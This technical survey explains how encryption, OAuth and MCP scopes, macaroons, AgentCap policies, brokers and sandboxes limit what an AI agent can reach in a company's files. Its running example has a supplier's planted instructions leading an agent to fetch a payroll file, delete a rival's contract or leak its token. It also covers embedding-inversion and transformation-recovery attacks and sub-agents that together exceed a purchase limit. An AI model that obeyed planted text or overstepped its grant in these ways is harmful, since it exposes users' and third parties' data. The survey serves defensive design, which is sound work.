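Garrison and colleagues find that encryption alone can enforce read access as long as an organisation only adds users, files and permissions. Once people or agents replace or delete files, the storage provider must also run a small monitor that checks signatures. A faster symmetric authentication code could not replace the signatures, because a provider able to check such a code could also forge one.

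### Searching encrypted files

Maya named her three contracts, but people often ask for something like "our packaging contracts" and leave the agent to find them. Agents commonly search with embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that represent passages of text. An encoder model produces them so that passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system encodes the question the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Giving a language model passages found this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

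An index of embeddings can reveal the contents of the files it describes, even if the files are encrypted. An attack called Vec2Text uses a trained model to rebuild text from its embedding. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's reconstructions of passages from a standard search dataset scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match. An agent that can read the index may therefore learn much of what is in the payroll file without opening the file.

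Encrypting the embeddings with ordinary encryption would destroy the distances that the search depends on, so something would have to decrypt them first. *Privacy-Aware RAG* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that gives each user a key and decrypts that user's passages and embeddings before comparing them with the question. The machine that performs the search therefore has access to the plaintext. If the agent searches with Maya's key, it searches everything she owns.

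Distance-preserving encryption lets a server compare embeddings without decrypting them. Ye and colleagues' version multiplies every embedding by a secret number *s* and adds random noise of length at most 3*sβ*/8 for a stored embedding and *sβ*/8 for a query, where *β* sets the precision. The noise can change the scaled distance between a query and a file by at most *sβ*/2, so a file that is closer to the query than another by more than *β* remains closer after encryption.

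This encryption reduced the BLEU score of the reconstructions from 83 to 12. Encrypting 128 queries added only 15 milliseconds to the roughly 80 needed to encode them.

The protection may be weaker than that score suggests. If the original embeddings all have length 1, as they do with many encoders, an attacker can estimate *s* from the average length of the stored embeddings. In the test, *s* was 3 and *β* was 0.2, so dividing by *s* leaves noise with a length of at most 0.075. Ye and colleagues rely on Vec2Text failing when its input changes slightly, and they don't report testing an attack trained to cope with the noise.

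The encrypted index also leaks information about which files resemble each other. By the same arithmetic, the noise meant to prevent this doesn't hide differences in distance greater than 1.5*β*. Repeated queries can also reveal which files someone uses often. To make those files harder to identify, Ye and colleagues add noise to the query before encrypting it, so the user has to fetch more files to be sure of getting the right ones. With 100,000 files and 768-number embeddings, finding the best five meant fetching 58 or 258, depending on the amount of noise.

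This scheme is designed to stop a cloud provider from reading files, and it does little to confine an agent. One key covers the whole index, so if Maya's agent holds it to search, the agent can decrypt all the embeddings and try to rebuild the text of all 4,000 files. To prevent this, a separate program would have to hold the key, run the search and return only what the grant covers.

### Access control by transformed embeddings

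Several recent designs try to build the access policy into the embeddings. Each policy has its own secret transformation, such as a rotation. A trusted server applies this transformation to the embeddings of documents under that policy and of queries from users entitled to read them. Permitted documents then stay close to the query, while the others end up far away.

One way to guarantee the separation is to append to each embedding an anchor, a vector of length *M* that is perpendicular to the anchors of all other policies. Similarity is measured by the inner product, which lies between −1 and 1 for embeddings of length 1. Matching anchors add *M*<sup>2</sup> to the score, and different anchors add nothing. A permitted document therefore scores at least *M*<sup>2</sup> − 1 and a forbidden one at most 1, so every permitted document ranks higher if *M*<sup>2</sup> > 2. Rescaling the vectors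 afterwards does not change the order.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published transformations and a combination of two of them, using encoders that produce vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. The test collection had 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the returned passages were forbidden. With the transformations, no query returned a forbidden passage.

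Nouyep and colleagues then considered a user who colludes with the cloud provider to get matched pairs, each an original embedding and its transformed version under a policy the user has no right to. A standard least-squares fit on enough pairs reveals the transformation. They counted how many pairs the user needs to reproduce 80% of the true top-ten search results, either by recovering the original embeddings or by forging a query that the index accepts.

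| Mechanism | Pairs to recover embeddings | Pairs to forge queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG (secret rotation and noise) | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Shared rotation with an anchor for each policy | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |
| Trans-RAG combined with the anchor | 200–400 | 500–1,800 |

Longer embeddings made forgery harder where each policy had its own secret transformation, but they did not make recovery harder. Forgery was easiest against the shared rotation, because a user can learn the rotation from documents they are allowed to read and then needs only one pair from the forbidden policy. Combining two mechanisms added almost no protection.

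The provider could also sort the stored embeddings by policy without any pairs or keys. A standard clustering method scored 0.97 to 1.00 at recovering the true groups, where 1 is perfect agreement. It scored about 0 on untransformed embeddings, so the transformations themselves reveal which documents share a policy.

The attack recovers only embeddings, but an inversion attack like Vec2Text could then recover text from them. It also requires access to the stored embeddings, which an agent that can only send queries through the trusted server does not have. Nouyep and colleagues suggest having the server authenticate each transformed query, which would block forged ones, and changing the transformations regularly, which would limit how many pairs anyone can collect.

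Each policy in the test covered 400 documents, more than enough to fill a list of ten results. But if Maya's grant covers only three short contracts, the search runs out of permitted passages and fills the remaining places with forbidden ones, unless the system applies a cut-off. A filter that removes forbidden documents before ranking avoids this, and in Nouyep and colleagues' test it found the relevant documents just as often as the transformations did.

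### Computing on ciphertext

Once the agent has found the right contracts, fully homomorphic encryption would let the model process them without seeing the plaintext. It provides operations on ciphertexts that correspond to addition and multiplication of the hidden numbers:

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊞ Enc(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊠ Enc(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

A language model mostly adds and multiplies numbers, and polynomials can approximate its other operations. A server could therefore run the model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer without being able to read either. CKKS, an encryption scheme well suited to language models, packs many numbers into each ciphertext and computes approximate results. Each multiplication reduces the number of further multiplications a ciphertext can support, and a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping restores that capacity.

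Computing on encrypted data is quickly getting faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that divides encrypted computations among several graphics processors. With it, BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, ran in 24.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. On eight newer H100s, it ran in 4.9 seconds.

Larger models are still far too slow for an agent's work. You et al. also ran Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a prompt containing 128 private tokens, or about 100 words. Just reading the prompt, without generating an answer, took 85 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 processor and 22 seconds on eight. Maya's three contracts might come to 20,000 tokens. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the length, eight processors would need nearly an hour before the model produced its first word,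 and an agent calls its model many times.

Single calculations on encrypted data are more realistic. Karthikeyan and colleagues use OpenFHE, an open-source library, for AgentCrypt's homomorphic option. Totalling an encrypted column of salaries, for example, requires only addition. But someone has to write the calculation as a fixed program, which is possible for a total or an average but hardly possible for a summary of a contract.

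Even a fast version of homomorphic encryption would not limit which files Maya's agent can access, although it would hide the contracts from the company that hosts the model. The program that runs the agent has to decrypt the model's output to find out which tool to call. If the supplier's planted text causes the model to output a request for the payroll file, the encrypted computation produces the same request, and the program decrypts it and carries it out.

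### Confidential hardware

Confidential hardware is a faster way to keep data from the host. The model works on plaintext inside a protected part of the processor, often called an enclave. The machine's owner and operating system cannot read the enclave's memory. Before sending anything, the user's software requests an attestation, a statement that identifies the code inside the enclave and is signed with a key built into the chip. If the user trusts that version of the code, the software sends the data over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

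Garrison and colleagues suggested using this hardware to reduce the work of revocation. The files would stay encrypted in the cloud, and a program in an enclave would hold the keys and the access policy, checking each request before releasing a file's key. Removing the agent from the 40-member role would then take one policy change instead of 8,040 encryptions, although the agent could keep any keys it had already received. They point out that the approach cannot work on services that only store files, and that flaws in the chip could expose data that a purely cryptographic system would protect.

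The guarantee now depends on the chip's maker, the secrecy of its signing keys and the attested code. Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it is safe to trust with the data. If an agent in an enclave follows the supplier's planted request, it is still running the code that Maya's software approved. To limit the agent, the enclave has to contain a reference monitor that the agent cannot alter, and the agent has to run outside that enclave or in a separate one.

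### Agents and end-to-end encryption

Messaging services such as Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption so that only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message. The sender's device encrypts it, the company passes on the ciphertext, and the recipient's device decrypts it. An agent on either device can be given the decrypted message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes three deployed systems in which AI assistants can process such messages: Apple Intelligence, Samsung's AI features and Meta AI in WhatsApp.

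The objection is that these assistants defeat the purpose of the encryption. Suppose a supplier sends Maya a confidential price in an encrypted chat. The messaging company cannot read it, but an agent with access to her screen or the app's stored messages can. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the price too. The supplier did not agree to this and cannot detect it. Better encryption would not prevent this, because Maya's device has to decrypt the message for her to read it.

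Recipients have always been free to show their messages to someone else. Maya could ask a human assistant to read her chats, and nobody would say that the encryption had failed. This is a good argument for letting an agent read a message that she deliberately hands over, but a much weaker one for letting it read every conversation by default, since one person's settings then expose everyone who writes to that person.

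Other approaches change where the model runs. If it runs on Maya's phone, no outside company has to receive the text, though she may have to use a smaller model. If it runs on confidential hardware, she can use a larger model and rely on the chip to prevent the operator from reading the text. Both approaches address the risk from a company hosting the model, but neither stops the agent from reading a conversation Maya never meant to share, or from following instructions in a planted message to send the supplier's price to someone else.

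Maya could instead let the agent see only the messages she selects, a grant as narrow as the one for her three contracts. The encryption cannot enforce that limit, because the phone has already decrypted the other messages. The app or the phone's operating system has to check each request from the agent and refuse any for messages she did not select.

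## Scoped credentials: how an access token limits an agent

An access token is a credential that specifies what the requester may do, and the agent's program sends it with every request. The drive can read all 4,000 files and uses the token to determine which to return, so the limit depends entirely on the drive's check. But access is easy to withdraw, because a token can expire after an hour and nobody has to re-encrypt a file.

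### From Maya's consent to the drive's check

Most large online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without having the password. The program that runs the agent is called the client. Maya controls access to the files in the drive, so an authorization server asks her for permission before it issues tokens to the client.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, applies OAuth to agents. In the contracts example, its flow works like this:

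1. The client asks the drive for a contract without a token. The drive refuses, and its reply names the scope that the request needs, such as "files:read". A scope is a label for a kind of access.
2. The client generates a random secret and opens Maya's browser at the authorization server. It passes along its own identity, the scope it wants, the name of the drive and a hash of the secret.
3. Maya signs in, sees what the client is asking for and approves it.
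4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
5. The client sends the server the code and the original secret. The server checks the secret against the hash from step 2, so anyone who intercepted only the code can't use it. It then returns an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to each request, and the drive checks it before returning a file.

The model takes no part in this. A typical token is a short signed text whose fields the drive checks one by one.

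| Field | Value for Maya's agent | What the drive checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | The signature matches that server's public key |
| Subject | Maya | Maya herself may open the file |
| Audience | The company drive | The token is for this service |
| Scope | files:read | The request is a read |
| Expiry | 3 p.m. today | It is not yet 3 p.m. |

The audience field stops the client from using the token at the payroll service. It also stops a dishonest service from taking a token that a client sent it and using it at the drive.

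Some services issue a random string instead of a signed token and look up its meaning through the authorization server. This adds a call to the server, but the server can cancel the token immediately. A drive that only checks signatures will usually accept a cancelled token until it expires.

Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server*, a guide to connecting agents to Google Drive, gives access tokens a one-hour lifetime. To avoid hourly sign-in prompts, it tells developers to request offline access, which gives the client a refresh token. The client can exchange this for new access tokens without asking Maya again. The one-hour expiry therefore limits how long a stolen access token is useful, but it doesn't end the agent's permission. To limit the grant to today, someone has to cancel the refresh token tonight.

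A token can also show that an agent is acting, which a login with Maya's password would hide. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the agent's identity, properties and limits to OAuth credentials. In one example, a doctor's agent logs into a medical portal with the doctor's credentials, and the portal gives it every record, including a video it cannot process. The agent returns an incomplete diagnosis with a caveat, which the doctor overlooks. Google now requires developers to mark a client as an AI agent before it can call the Drive server on a user's behalf.

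### 4,000 files or three

Suppose the company uses Google Drive. In Google's list of scopes, "drive.readonly" lets an app "See and download all your Google Drive files". The "drive.file" scope covers only files that the user opens or creates with the app. With "drive.file", the client can display Google's file picker, a window where Maya selects the three contracts from her drive.

With "drive.readonly", the agent can access all 4,000 files, which is 3,997 more than the three Maya selected. With "drive.file", it can access only those three. If the supplier's planted text gets the agent to request the payroll file, the drive returns it under "drive.readonly" but refuses under "drive.file" because Maya never selected it.

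However, "drive.file" also permits editing and deleting, and Google's list has no read-only version of it. A planted instruction could therefore make the agent rewrite or delete a rival supplier's contract, which "drive.readonly" would prevent. Maya has to choose between letting the agent read 4,000 files and letting it edit or delete three.

An app's access also grows as the user selects more files. According to Google's *Overview of desktop and mobile apps*, an app can later get a new token to read and modify files the user has already granted to it. If Maya runs 20 such tasks through the same app, with three new files each time, the app can access 60 files by the last task, unless someone has removed the earlier files.

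Google wants developers to prefer the narrow scope. *Requesting Minimum Scopes* classes "drive.readonly" as restricted, so public apps need extra verification to use it. Developers should request it only if they can justify why selecting individual files doesn't suit their app. Yet in the instructions for its own Drive server for agents, Google tells developers to add both "drive.readonly" and "drive.file". The sample task is to summarise a file called "Marketing Plan", which the agent must first find by searching the drive.

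Google adds some protection by asking the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sharing files or moving them to the trash. It also advises against having an agent process documents from unverified sources, since these may contain hidden instructions. Maya can't follow that advice, because the agent's task is to read suppliers' documents.

### Asking for named files

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard known as RFC 9396, replace the short label with a structured description of the access. A request for Maya's three contracts could look like this:

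```json
{
  "type": "company_drive",
  "permissions": [
    {"path": "/contracts/alder.pdf", "access": ["read"]},
    {"path": "/contracts/birch.pdf", "access": ["read"]},
    {"path": "/contracts/cedar.pdf", "access": ["read"]}
  ]
}
```

The authorization server shows Maya these details, records what she approves and makes it available to the drive, which enforces it. The server must reject a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise, because ignoring an unknown field could discard a restriction and result in a broader token than Maya approved.

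The client doesn't have to know the file names in advance. It can ask to read some contracts and let Maya choose them on the consent screen. The server then fills in the details. This would combine the precision of Google's picker with read-only access.

A careless request can still grant too much. If it uses the standard's common fields to list several actions and several kinds of data in one object, it covers every combination. For example, a client that only needs to read contracts and write summaries could also get permission to overwrite contracts and read summaries if it puts "read", "write", "contracts" and "summaries" in a single object. To get only the two permissions it needs, it has to send a separate object for each.

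Every service that adopts the standard has to define its own types and decide how to explain them on the consent screen. Lodderstedt and colleagues also point out that there is no general way to tell whether one request is broader than another, since "write" may include "read" at one service but not at another. General-purpose software therefore can't confirm that a sub-agent is asking for less than its parent has. Clients also have no standard way to find out what details a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard, addresses this gap.

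| Maya's grant | drive.readonly | drive.file | Rich request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three contracts | All 4,000 files | The three she selects | The three she approves |
| Reading only | Yes | Also editing and deleting | Yes |
| Today only | Until someone cancels it | Until someone cancels it | If the service supports an end date |
| A summary, sent only to Maya | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by the drive |

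The last row doesn't change because the drive only handles the read. A service can restrict who receives the data when it does the sending itself. The standard's main example is a token for paying 123.50 euros to one named merchant. The bank makes the transfer, so it can refuse any other amount or payee. A mail service could accept a token that permits messages only to Maya. That would limit where the agent can send email, but the agent might have other ways to send the summary.

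### The MCP rules of July 2026

Agents increasingly reach services through MCP. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a drive, and the program that runs the agent connects to it as a client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. The version released on 28 July 2026 tightened the authorization rules, but whoever sets up the server still decides much of what an agent can reach.

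Authorization is optional in MCP, so a compliant server can accept requests from anyone who can connect to it. The OAuth flow applies only to servers that clients reach over HTTP, the web's usual protocol. A server that runs on Maya's laptop and exchanges messages directly with the client should take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. In that case there is no consent screen, and the agent can do whatever the stored credential permits. If that credential is a key to the whole drive, the agent can reach all 4,000 files.

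When a server uses OAuth, each token must be issued for that particular server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* note that this binding also requires support from the authorization server. Clients must send the server's name even if the authorization server will ignore it.

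The rules on scope are weaker. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, as in step 1 above, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's operator writes it. If a drive server lists "files:read", "files:write" and "files:share" without specifying which are needed, Maya's client requests all three scopes, although it only needs to read three contracts.

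An agent may also find during a task that its token is too narrow. The server then refuses the request and should name the missing scopes, and the client starts what MCP calls a step-up request. If *S* is the set of scopes the client has already requested and *C* is the set the server has just named, the client asks for

*S*′ = *S* ∪ *C*.

The union keeps the agent from losing access it needs for other steps. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers this important for long-running agents that need more permissions as they work. But the set of scopes can only grow, because nothing in the procedure removes a scope once the agent has finished with it. For example, an agent that needed write access for one minute in the morning will request it again with every later step-up.

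The union also starts from the scopes the client requested, which may be more than Maya approved. If she refused "files:share" in the morning, the client would ask for it again at its next step-up. A planted instruction can also trigger a step-up. The client should ask Maya for more access when the model tries something its token doesn't cover, so the supplier's text could cause a consent screen to appear. She would then have to notice that summarising contracts doesn't require sharing files.

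### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

An MCP server often has to call another service. If the server that Maya's agent uses fetches contracts from a separate archive, it can't forward the agent's token, because the archive should reject a token with the wrong audience. The server needs a new token that still shows it is working for Maya.

RFC 8693, an OAuth standard from 2020, defines token exchange for this purpose. The MCP server sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and requests a token for the archive. The new token can name Maya as the subject and the MCP server as the "actor", the party using her access. The archive can then identify both the person whose permission applies and the server making the request. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Maya and the archive can't detect that another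 party is involved.

The new token can have a narrower scope and an earlier expiry, but the standard doesn't require this. The authorization server applies its own policy, and a server with a lax policy could exchange a token that covers three files for one that covers the whole archive. Cancelling the original token also doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because under the standard the exchange creates no lasting link between them. If Maya withdraws her grant, the MCP server may be able to keep reading until its own token expires.

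### Stolen tokens

MCP clients send bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Copies can end up in log files, error messages or settings files. An agent with a shell tool might print its settings, which would put the token into the model's context. A planted instruction could then make the agent send the token to the supplier, which could use it from its own computer until it expired. Checks on the agent's tool calls would not cover those requests.

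A sender-bound token works only with a private key. Under RFC 9449, an OAuth standard from 2023, the client creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the client signs a short statement containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The drive checks that signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint. If the supplier has only the token, it can't sign the statement.

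This helps only if the private key is better protected than the token. If both are in the same folder, the agent can leak both. The signed statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can't show that nobody changed the contents.

Sender-binding doesn't stop an injection in which the agent makes the forbidden request itself. When the model requests the payroll file, Maya's client signs the statement with the right key and attaches the right token. The drive's sender check passes because the request does come from Maya's client.

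### Macaroons

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server for each new token. Macaroons, introduced by Birgisson and colleagues in 2014, are tokens that any holder can make a more restricted version of without contacting anyone. Deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one is called attenuation.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short value. Someone who has both can compute the value easily, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to the key. The drive starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier *n* for a token that can read all of Maya's files, and computes

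*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *n*).

It gives Maya's software *n* and *s*<sub>0</sub>. The software adds the restriction *c*<sub>1</sub>, "only the three contracts", using *s*<sub>0</sub> as the key, and then *c*<sub>2</sub>, "only before 6 p.m. today", using the result as the next key:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>)

*s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>)

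The agent's client receives *n*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, but not *s*<sub>0</sub> or *s*<sub>1</sub>. When the drive receives the token with a request, it starts from *K*, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with *s*<sub>2</sub>. It then checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

Suppose the agent tries to remove the time limit by sending only *n*, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. The drive computes *s*<sub>1</sub>, which doesn't match *s*<sub>2</sub>, and refuses the request. The agent would have to send *s*<sub>1</sub> instead, but it can't work that out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. It can't change "6 p.m." to "midnight" either, because it would need *s*<sub>1</sub> to compute the matching value.

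Adding a restriction requires only *s*<sub>2</sub>. If the agent hands the first contract to a sub-agent, its client can add *c*<sub>3</sub>, "only alder.pdf", and compute *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>3</sub>). If *P*(*M*) is the set of requests that macaroon *M* permits, adding a restriction *c* gives

*P*(*M* + *c*) = *P*(*M*) ∩ {requests that satisfy *c*}.

An intersection is never larger than the original set, so the sub-agent can't gain access this way, whatever text the restriction contains. The drive has to reject any restriction it can't interpret, because ignoring one would widen access.

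The guarantee covers only what someone can derive from the token they received. If the sub-agent finds the earlier *s*<sub>2</sub> in a shared log, it can use the broader version of the token. As with any symmetric authentication code, anyone who can check a macaroon with *K* can also forge one, so a company can't give *K* to services it doesn't fully trust. Digital signatures avoid this problem.

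Someone also has to choose the restrictions, because the cryptography can't correct a choice that was too broad at the start. If nobody adds *c*<sub>1</sub>, the agent holds a valid macaroon for 4,000 files. Maya's software can add it because she named the contracts. Zhou and Zhang note that some newer designs, such as CAPMAS, choose the scope automatically by comparing its meaning with the task, and that attenuation then keeps later holders from expanding it.

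### AgentCap

In *AgentCap* (November 2026), the agent needs a new token for each tool call instead of one for the whole session. The policy engine first checks seven conditions:

- The agent isn't under quarantine.
- The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come only from untrusted text.
- The policy allows the purpose that the agent declares.
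- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent has already obtained any permissions that this one depends on.
- The new permission wouldn't create a forbidden combination with others in the session.

The example policy for a banking agent permits a transfer only after the agent has obtained permission to check the balance. The token expires after 30 seconds and can be used for only one call.

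The check on arguments provides much of the protection against injection, because the model supplies the declared purpose and a misled model can declare a permitted one. Suppose Maya's policy allows reading files from the drive and treats the file's path as a sensitive argument. Her request names the three contracts, so the engine accepts their paths. The payroll file's path appears only in the supplier's contract, so the engine blocks the attempt to read it. The engine would also block a price schedule that another contract legitimately refers to, until Maya named that file herself.

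In AgentCap, agents can pass tokens on to other agents in the same session. A sub-agent's token must keep the same action and resource as the original, may not last longer or permit more calls, and must allow fewer further handovers. An agent with one token for a folder of contracts therefore couldn't pass on access to just a single file in it. Macaroons allow that kind of narrowing, but AgentCap's policy would need a separate resource for each file.

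The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. By default, the agent loses write access after the second and goes into quarantine after the third. A normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. In the example banking policy, a transfer requires a score of 0.8, so a single refused call would block transfers until the agent had made 79 normal calls. An attacker who couldn't redirect a payment might still be able to stop payments.

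The researchers tested two models, with and without AgentCap, on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, in areas such as banking and travel, and 949 runs with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 runs with an attack, and the researchers added 51 without one.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when not attacked |
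|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change what the model wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive. The rest reached the agent through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. GPT-5.4 worked under policies with the same gaps, so its two zeros partly reflect how that model responded to these particular attacks. Nobody adapted the attacks to get around AgentCap's rules.

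The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, then froze them before testing. A company rarely has a complete list of what its staff will ask for. For comparison, they ran Progent, in which the model generates the policy during the task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of the tasks when not attacked, compared with 78% for AgentCap, often because Progent's policies rejected legitimate arguments that the model had left out.

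In a smaller test, expiry and call limits achieved little by themselves. The scenario included three malicious calls, and AgentCap blocked all three while completing the intended work. A comparison system that checked only expiry and the number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its call limit.

### Two valid tokens, one permitted purchase

Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy one replacement laptop. The agent divides the search between two sub-agents and gives each a token that permits buying one item. Both tokens are valid and each sub-agent stays within its limit, but together they buy two laptops. Zhou and Zhang use a case like this to show that authority depends on events that no single credential records.

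Attenuation doesn't prevent it. If the parent's token permits *b* purchases and sub-agent *i* receives a token for *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, attenuation guarantees that each *b*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *b*. The grant requires

*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *b*.

If *b* = 1 and two tokens each allow one purchase, each token passes the first test, but together they allow two purchases. AgentCap's rule for passing on tokens has the same form, since it compares a sub-agent's allowance only with its parent's. The parent could instead divide its allowance between the sub-agents, but with only one laptop to buy, one of them would get no allowance, even if it found the better offer.

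A shared count solves the problem if the system checks it and reserves a purchase in one indivisible step, so that the first reservation succeeds and the second fails. If these are separate steps, both sub-agents might see that one purchase remains and both go ahead. Macaroons suit such a count because every version derived from the same token keeps the identifier *n*. The shop could allow one purchase for each *n*, however many restricted copies exist. It would need to keep a record to do this, and several shops would have to share that record.

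Retries cause the same problem with just one agent. If the shop's reply doesn't arrive, the agent can't tell whether the order went through, and ordering again could buy a second laptop. Many services recognise a repeated order by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a failure, for example by splitting the order or trying another tool, so that the new attempt lacks the original identifier. They recommend keeping the reservation until someone finds out what happened to the first order. Cancelling the token before then blocks another attempt but doesn't cancel an order the shop has already received.

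Limits on data access can multiply in the same way. If a company lets an agent look up at most ten customer records, and the agent gives each of five sub-agents a token for ten, the sub-agents can read up to 50 between them.

### Keeping the credential away from the model

A credential broker is a program that holds tokens and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent's program sends the broker a request without a credential. The broker checks the request against the grant, attaches the token, forwards the request to the service and returns only the result. Zhou and Zhang describe two versions. MiniScope handles an agent's requests for a session without giving the agent any reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and the program that holds the credential carries out only an operation that matches it.

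South and colleagues argue for this separation using the example of a flight booking. Maya could put her credit card number in the agent's context and tell it to stay within a budget, but then the limit depends on the model following her instruction, and the number can leak. They suggest instead giving the agent permission to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit.

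A broker can also enforce limits that the service doesn't offer. Google has no scope that grants read-only access to three chosen files, but a broker with a "drive.readonly" token could forward requests to read those files and refuse all others. The agent could then read only those three files, even though the token covers 4,000.

This moves the trust to the broker. If the broker attaches the token to any request the agent sends, the agent can still get the payroll file without ever seeing the credential, as with a key in a hardware chip. The broker therefore has to meet the requirements for a reference monitor. It is also an attractive target for attackers, because a broker that serves a whole company holds the credentials for every agent.

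### Does a valid token mean a permitted request?

A valid token establishes that the authorization server issued it for this drive, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Concluding that the request is within Maya's grant requires several further premises.

One is that the token contains every limit in the grant. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail, and the mail service then correctly accepts a message to Bob. They state the requirement as

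α(*E*) ⊆ *P*,

where *P* is what the approved policy allows, *E* is everything that the credentials and checks let through, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. With "drive.readonly", *E* includes reading the payroll file and *P* does not, so the premise is false before the agent has done anything.

The service also has to interpret the token as its issuer intended. If a client asks for "write" access to a summaries folder, and the drive's rules treat "write" as including "read", the agent can read old summaries that Maya never mentioned. If a permission identifies a contract by its path, and someone later saves a different document under the same name, the permission may apply to that document instead. An update could also make a summarising tool send its input to an outside company without changing the tool's name or the token's scope.

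Another premise is that the sender is the program Maya authorised. With a bearer token, the only evidence of this is the token itself. A sender-bound token is good evidence as long as the private key is safe.

Even when the right program sends a request, someone else may have determined its contents. Maya gave the agent access to three files so it could read and summarize them, but her token also permits deletion. If one supplier's contract contains an instruction to delete another's and the agent follows it, the drive receives a request from the right client with a valid token and adequate scope. The request doesn't show where the instruction came from. AgentCap's check on the source of arguments is meant to supply that information, and it has to run somewhere with access to what the agent has read.

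Finally, the grant must still be in force and must not be used up. The laptop purchases fail this condition, as does a signed token that the drive still accepts after Maya has changed her mind.

A refusal is easier to interpret than an acceptance. If the drive checks every request properly, the agent can't get anything from it that the token doesn't cover, even if the model has followed the supplier's instructions completely. Hagverdiyev's experiment with narrow credentials supports this. But the token, like encryption, doesn't protect copies elsewhere, such as a payroll file that Maya has downloaded to a laptop the agent can read.

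## Sandboxes: limiting what the agent's process can reach

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It can protect the readable copies that encryption and access tokens leave exposed. Suppose the drive's desktop app keeps 200 recently used files on Maya's laptop, including the three contracts and the payroll file. An agent running as an ordinary program under Maya's account can read all 200.

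### Three kinds of boundary

The simplest limit is a list of permitted tools and paths that the agent program checks before running a tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules like this for its built-in file tools. According to a University of Vermont guide, the check runs inside the Claude Code process. If Maya denies access to the payroll file and the model calls the Read tool on it, the program blocks the call.

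Such a list fails once the agent can run other programs. The model can write a Python script that opens the payroll file, and the agent program receives only a command to run Python. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) explains that an application cannot monitor or control what happens inside a separate process it starts. A hijacked agent with a shell can therefore still access anything Maya's account can.

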